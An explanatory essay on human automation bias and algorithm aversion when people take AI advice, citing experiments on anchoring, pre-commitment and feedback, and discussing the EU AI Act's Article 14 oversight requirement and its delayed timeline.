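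People often fail to make the most of good advice. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. When the AI was the better one, the combination typically did worse than the AI alone, so people must have been overriding it when they shouldn't have.

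Recchia and colleagues told participants that a model was right most of the time but not always. In one study, people who then researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Because everyone had received the same information about the model, the study could not measure the warning's effect. But it does show that people can still be unable to tell which answers to doubt after an accurate general statement about an AI's reliability.

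### Writing down an answer first

If the manager had written down 100 before looking at the AI's forecast, she would not have to guess how far the forecast had moved her. She would only have to decide how much weight it deserves. If she settled on 0.2, she would say 112, however influenced she felt. With only a warning, she has to judge both how far the forecast moved her and how much weight it deserves.

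Naaman told Science News Explores that he does this himself, turning to AI only after writing down his own thoughts so that he knows the initial idea is his. This is his personal practice, not a research finding, but it follows from the arithmetic.

Recording a person's opinion beforehand can help her correct for AI influence only if she remembers it or sees it again. In the second experiment on writing suggestions, every participant had given an opinion weeks earlier, and the users' opinions still shifted. The researchers used the earlier answers to measure that shift. A simple extension would be to show people their earlier answers after they had written their essays, which would directly test the effect of showing people their own shift.

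So far, the evidence for such feedback comes from studies of other biases. The detective game showed players how biased they had been, and people corrected their own ratings more when they thought an algorithm had made them. Neither result isolates the effect of telling people how large their bias is.

A better experiment would have four groups make forecasts with an AI's help. One group would receive a general warning, another would see how far the advice had moved them, a third would see the AI's past record, and the fourth would see both the shift and the record. People who saw only the shift might remove all of it, which would make their forecasts better if the AI was poor but worse if it was good. Only the fourth group would have the information to judge how much of the shift to keep, so its forecasts should be the most accurate with either AI.

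Giving an answer before seeing the AI's advice takes time, and people may cling to that answer because they have committed to it. The answer can also stop being independent. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Participants gave a first answer, saw an AI's advice and then answered again. One version of the AI had learned from data with too many dengue cases.

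This procedure let the researchers score each kind of mistake separately. They could see whether a person kept her answer when she was right at first and the AI was wrong, and whether she switched when she was wrong and the AI was right. When the person and the AI agreed from the start, the researchers could not tell whether the advice had mattered. The weight on advice cannot be calculated in that case either, because its formula divides by zero.

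But the researchers noticed that repeated use of the AI could also change people's *first* answers. Someone who has seen the AI suggest dengue for twenty patients may think of dengue for the twenty-first before seeing any advice. Comparing her two answers would then understate the AI's influence, because the AI has already affected the first one. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* used a safer design to study AI-generated images. Fifty people judged which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after seeing the images, and another 50 saw abstract patterns instead. The first round gives a baseline that the images could not have influenced, and the second group shows how much answers change with repetition alone.

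An older idea is to give people more time. As Beck and colleagues note, Rastogi and others found in 2022 that people anchored more on an AI's suggestions when they had less time to decide. Time limits made almost no difference to ordinary anchoring in Röseler and colleagues' later experiments, so the benefit may depend on how people use the extra time. Working out an independent answer should help, but rereading the suggestion probably would not. In *Bias in the Loop*, people who spent longer on the task accepted fewer wrong suggestions but also rejected more correct ones. They chose their own pace, so this is not evidence that slowing people down would have the same effect.

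People can also ask for the case against a suggestion. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, some of the 192 participants read the model's arguments for both answers before discussing the question with it. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not more accurate overall. The model was right on three-quarters of the questions, so a small loss on those could have cancelled a larger gain on the rest, or the gain may have been too small to show in the overall result. Opposing arguments can also push people away from a good answer, as they can with anchors.

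### The EU's awareness requirement

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in education, asylum decisions and criminal proceedings. Under Article 14 of the Act (European Commission, *Article 14* page), companies must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to stay aware that they may rely on the output automatically or too much, a tendency the Act calls **automation bias**.

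Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act contains the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias. Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, although algorithm aversion can also distort oversight.

The requirement was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments delayed it. According to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's third annex now apply from 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, under the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, providers and users of systems intended for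 public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that companies will try to satisfy the requirement with a notice in the manual, and they argue that the law should be read as requiring measures that work. The experiments on writing suggestions support their concern, since plainly telling people that the tool was biased did not help the average user. An overseer who reads that people over-rely on AI may agree but assume that this applies to her colleagues and not to her.

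They also worry that measures against automation bias could lead overseers to discount an AI's output too much, which would be a new bias against AI if it became systematic. The Act's wording makes this possible because it mentions only the error of relying on AI too much. If an overseer gives an AI a weight of 0.5 when it deserves 0.8, reading about automation bias gives them a reason only to lower the weight further.

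Laux and Ruschemeier add that companies may have an incentive to encourage this. The Act mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance, so a provider could play it safe by designing a system that prompts overseers to object. The resulting mistakes would harm both the organisation using the system and the people it makes decisions about. For example, a person loses money if an overseer overrides a sound recommendation to grant her a benefit, even though the oversight is meant to protect her.

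Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this could happen, but they do not report an experiment on overseers. The evidence makes their argument more plausible for some measures than for others. A general notice probably has too little effect to cause much overcorrection. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a forceful message about whose side the AI is on can reduce the influence of even accurate arguments. Making it easier to object increases rejections of both right and wrong suggestions.

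Some extra rejections of AI advice may be worthwhile. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have chosen to tolerate human mistakes so that people keep control of decisions. An overseer may also be right to override a system that is probably correct if a mistake would be disastrous, just as a pilot may be right to turn back even though she probably has enough fuel.

Automation bias would be hard to prove in court, because a single decision rarely shows it and the right decision may itself be in dispute. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system that selects 30% of women and 40% of men. Its provider has promised that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's, but the women's rate is 75% of the men's. An overseer who accepts the result may have deferred to the system, or may have judged the selection fair for other reasons. With ten candidates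 of each sex, the system would have selected three women and four men, a difference of one person.

They suggest that experts could examine records of the oversight process, such as how long each decision took. But in *Bias in the Loop*, people spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they got it right or wrong. Decision times may therefore reveal little about the quality of oversight, though very short ones could still expose an overseer who approves everything unread.

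Organisations could collect better evidence by having overseers record, for a random sample of cases, one decision before seeing the AI's output and a final decision afterwards. The difference would show how far the output moves them. Where the right answer later becomes known, as it does for a sales forecast or many diagnoses, the records would also show whether they should have moved more or less. In an asylum case the right answer may never be known, and the records could then show only that the AI had changed the decision.
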